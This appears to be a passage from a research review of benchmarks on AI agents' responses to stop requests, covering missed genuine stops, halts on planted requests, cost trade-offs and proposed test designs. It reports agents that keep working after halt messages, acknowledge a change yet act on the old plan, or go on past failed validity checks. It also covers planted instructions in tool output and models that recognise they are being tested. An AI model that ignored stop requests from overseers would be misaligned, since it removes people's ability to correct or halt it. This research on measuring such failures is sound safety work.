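| Model | Missed stops, all six wordings | Missed stops, same wording | Halts on planted requests | Plausible range |
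|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0% | 0% | 26 of 32 | 64–93% |
| Grok 4.6 | 7.3% | 0% | 15 of 32 | 29–65% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 3.7% | 0% | 12 of 32 | 21–56% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 6.7% | 0% | 5 of 32 | 5–33% |
| Kimi K3 | 29.1% | 0% | 5 of 32 | 5–33% |
| Fable 5 | 23.0% | 4% | 1 of 32 | 0–16% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 47.5% | 18% | 0 of 32 | 0–11% |

The researchers conclude that agents that cannot check a request's source trade one failure for the other. The first and third columns give this some support. Models that missed more genuine requests tended to halt on fewer planted ones, with a rank correlation of −0.74. But with only seven models, chance alone would produce a correlation at least this strong, in either direction, about 7% of the time.

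DeepSeek does not fit the pattern. It missed about as many genuine requests as Grok but halted on a third as many planted ones. Sensitivity (d'), calculated from these two columns, ranges from about 0.9 for Gemini to 2.5 for DeepSeek and 2.6 for Fable 5, so the models differ in how well they distinguish genuine requests from planted ones as well as in how readily they halt.

The evidence for a trade-off is even weaker when genuine and planted orders have the same wording. Five of the seven models obeyed all 50 genuine orders, but they halted on 5 to 26 of the planted ones. Kimi and DeepSeek avoided most false halts without missing any genuine orders, although a model with no misses in 50 could still have a true miss rate of up to 7%.

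DeepSeek's good result may not hold elsewhere. On SWE-bench, where the researchers planted no requests, it missed 16% of genuine requests, more than any other model. Twenty of the 32 planted requests were in code files, so the totals mostly reflect how agents treat text inside code.

Which model did best depends on the cost ratio. Suppose each model receives 100 genuine and 100 planted requests and errs at the rates in the first and third columns. If both errors cost 1, DeepSeek has the lowest total cost, 22, followed by Fable 5 at 26. With the file deletion costs of 9 for a missed stop and 1 for a false halt, GPT-5.6-Sol has the lowest total, 71, while DeepSeek has 76 and Fable 5 drops to fifth with 210.

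### Giving an agent permission to stop

A sentence in the instructions can change how readily an agent stops, though the effect varies widely between models. *DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gave 13 models 97 data analysis tasks based on industrial quality control. At certain points the agent has to check whether its next step is valid, for instance whether a measuring gauge is reliable enough to use. If the check fails, the agent should stop or change course. The same points also appear with data that pass the check, so an agent that always stops does badly. Evidence in the task prompts these stops, rather than a remark from a user.

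Under the ordinary instructions, the models nearly always continued. At decision points that appeared in both versions, they were right 92% of the time when they should have continued and 19% of the time when they should not have.

Peng and colleagues then told the models that a justified stop counted as completing the task and that invalid work would earn no credit. GPT-6 Astra's correct stops rose from 23% to 79%, while its correct continuations fell from 82% to 67%. DeepSeek V4 Pro's correct stops stayed at 23%, and its correct continuations fell from 79% to 77%.

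Each run contains 52 decisions where the agent should stop or change course and 248 where it should continue, so GPT-6 Astra gained about 29 correct stops and lost about 37 correct continuations. The permission was worthwhile if a missed stop is at least 1.3 times as bad as a wrong decision when the agent should have continued. Some of those wrong decisions were detours into an unnecessary analysis rather than needless stops.

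On a subset of 32 tasks, stating the statistical rules raised DeepSeek's correct stops to 44% and left its continuations almost unchanged. For GPT-6 Astra, the same rules cut correct continuations by 42 percentage points without a clear gain in correct stops. An instruction such as "stop if the user seems unsure" is likely to affect models just as unevenly, so developers who add one should test again for both unnecessary stops and missed stops whenever the model changes.

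The 19% figure comes from strict scoring, in which running a forbidden calculation is an error even if the agent's report leaves out the result. Quality-control experts also judged a sample of reports by the claims in them. In cases where the agent should have stopped, they found 50% of the decisions correct, compared with 17% for the same sample under strict scoring.

A model that halts readily in one setting may not do so in another. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. The agent should carry out one task in each pair, but refuse or ask about the other, which has a single change such as a missing detail or a contradiction. Gemini 3.1 Pro halted on most of the planted requests in *ShutdownMod*, but in *AgentAbstain* it more often erred by going ahead. It was right on 90.5% of the tasks it should have carried out and 65.4% of those it should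 not have.

### Noticing a stop request and obeying it

An agent can fail to stop because it didn't register the request, or it can register the request and continue anyway. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* distinguishes these two failures. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, were checking a server's disk, memory and processor when they received a message telling them to halt. The message appeared in a command's output in 20 of the 40 trials and in the conversation in the other 20.

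Neither model stopped in any trial. They ran about 2.5 more commands on average, which was essentially the rest of the job. They never mentioned the halt message when it was in the command output, but they acknowledged it all 20 times when it was in the conversation, typically after finishing the work.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did much better with the message in the command output, acknowledging 19 of 20 halts and stopping after 16. All three models are old, and GPT-4o is from 2024, so these rates are a poor guide to current agents. But Claude Sonnet 5, a more recent model, still stopped after at most 5 of 20 halts in a similar test with simulated tools.

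An agent may be right to ignore a halt message in command output, because planted instructions can also appear there. But it should treat a remark typed by the user as coming from the user.

The same study also had the program that runs the agent's commands detect the halt message and end the session. This worked in all 120 trials, compared with 28 of 120 when the decision was left to the models. But the program checked for a fixed code at the start of a line, so it could not have interpreted an ambiguous remark such as "maybe stop?"

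Agents also often fail to act on what they know when the evidence comes from their own work. In 272 decisions in *DMAIC-Bench*, an agent correctly reported a figure showing that it should stop or change course, but it took the right action in only 71 of them.

Zou and colleagues found a subtler version in web agents, where an agent accepts a change but acts on only part of it. One agent was comparing walking and driving times when the user changed the starting point. It acknowledged the change but left the old address in the map's form, so its answer was for the wrong journey. An agent told to leave the photos alone could likewise say "understood" and keep working through a list of files that still included them.

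The InterruptBench test used 165 web tasks and, by default, sent additions, corrections and withdrawals about 60% of the way through. Claude Opus 4.5, the best of six models, completed about 55% of tasks after a requirement was added, while Mistral Large 3, the weakest, completed about 23%. Part of that gap reflects the models' general ability to use websites.

Withdrawing a detail is the closest of the three to a stop request, but it was the weakest test of whether the agent had acted on the message, because agents that never received the withdrawal still succeeded fairly often. Agents that never received a correction almost always failed, so success after a correction was good evidence that the agent had acted on it.

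### Doubt about who is asking and doubt about what they mean

The signature check in *ShutdownMod* verifies who sent a request. It would not help an agent interpret "maybe stop?" from a user at the keyboard, because the agent already knows who is speaking but not what they want. The agent would need to ask, and *ShutdownMod* gave agents no way to do so.

Agents used the check after 73% of requests on SWE-bench, 47% on Terminal-Bench and 74% on SWE-chat. This is a mildly encouraging sign that agents would also pause to ask, since many were willing to take an extra step before deciding. But every request came with a reminder that the check existed, and checking a signature takes none of the user's time, unlike asking the user a question.

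Tests that use only firm requests also omit the remarks an agent should not act on. In InterruptBench, an agent would be right to treat every message as an instruction. With real users, an agent that did so would halt by mistake when someone was only thinking aloud. *ShutdownMod* tests the kind of orders that developers' codes of conduct already cover, and its planted requests are unauthorised but unambiguous.

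These results also don't show how anyone labelled the training data. Qwen's 47.5% could come from stop remarks that a majority of annotators marked "continue". It could equally come from rewards for finishing tasks, or from training the model to distrust instructions in command output, because each of these would also make an agent carry on.

### How to measure responses to hesitant remarks

A test of how agents respond to hesitant remarks needs some cases where the speaker wanted the agent to halt and some where they did not. Each case should be labelled using the speaker's own later account rather than annotators' votes. A report should give the rates of missed stops and false halts separately.

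The paired scoring in *AgentAbstain* is a good model for combining measures of halting too readily and too rarely. An agent gets credit only if it is right on both tasks in a pair, so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero, and one that chooses at random without reading the task can't average more than 25%. For stop remarks, a pair could use the same words at the same stage of similar tasks, with something on the screen making it clear that one speaker was worried and the other was joking. The separate rates should still be reported alongside the combined score, because agents with similar scores can make different errors. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 both scored about 59%, but Opus was better at holding back than at acting (79.0% against 76.5%), while Gemini was better at acting.

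Tests should report separately how often an agent asks for clarification. Liu and colleagues count a refusal and a clarifying question as the same success, which suits tasks that nobody should carry out as written. With stop remarks, this scoring would hide an agent that asks about everything. Such an agent might make no false halts and miss no stops, yet be exhausting to work with. The test should also record whether the agent stopped working while it waited for an answer, and whether it followed that answer.

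A developer can see how an agent handles disagreement by plotting how often it halts against the vote share, using many remarks at each level. Ideally, the labelling rules discussed earlier would produce quite different curves. The table assumes ten annotators, the file deletion costs and an agent that samples its action from the probabilities it learned.

| Labelling rule | Halts at vote share 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
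|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Soft label | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
| Cost-weighted soft label | 0% | 69% | 86% | 93% | 97% |
| Any annotator | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A real agent's curve would be messier. Matching one of these rows would not prove how the developer labelled the data, because a soft-label agent that always takes its more likely action also produces the majority row. But the curve does show where the agent switches from mostly continuing to mostly halting, and a developer can compare that point with the task's halting threshold.

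*Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) fitted curves of this kind to 44 open models deciding whether to use a tool. It used each curve's steepness to measure sensitivity and its crossing point to measure the criterion. The models' decisions depended on whether the evidence favoured the tool, but hardly at all on how strongly it did. If agents treat stop remarks the same way, the halting rate may jump at some share of annotator votes for "stop" instead of rising steadily with that share.

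Running the same remarks in tasks with different stakes would show whether the agent considers the consequences of an error. If it halts after "maybe stop?" equally often when deleting files without a backup and when listing them, it is ignoring that difference. To find out why it went wrong, the tester can take a copy of the conversation and ask the model how likely the user is to want a halt. An answer of 0.02 suggests that it misread the remark. An answer of 0.4 from an agent that kept deleting suggests that it recognized the user might want a halt but set its threshold for halting too high, although the stated probability may not be what determines its actions.

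Such a test would need far more than 32 cases per model. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a 5% and a 10% error rate, it would need about 430 remarks of each kind for each model. Ten remarks inserted into one task provide less information than ten remarks spread across ten tasks, because the agent may treat all the remarks within a task alike.

Recorded sessions from real users would be the best setting for these tests, partly because a model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. *ShutdownMod* used two other models to estimate the probability that each conversation was an evaluation. The estimates averaged 0.79 for the SWE-chat conversations, close to the 0.81 for a separate set of genuine user conversations, and 0.95 and 0.98 for the two benchmarks.

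Real sessions would also show how common stop requests are, which matters as much as the error rates. If only 50 of 1,000 remarks are real stop requests, and an agent halts after 90% of those and 10% of the rest, it will halt correctly 45 times and wrongly 95 times.
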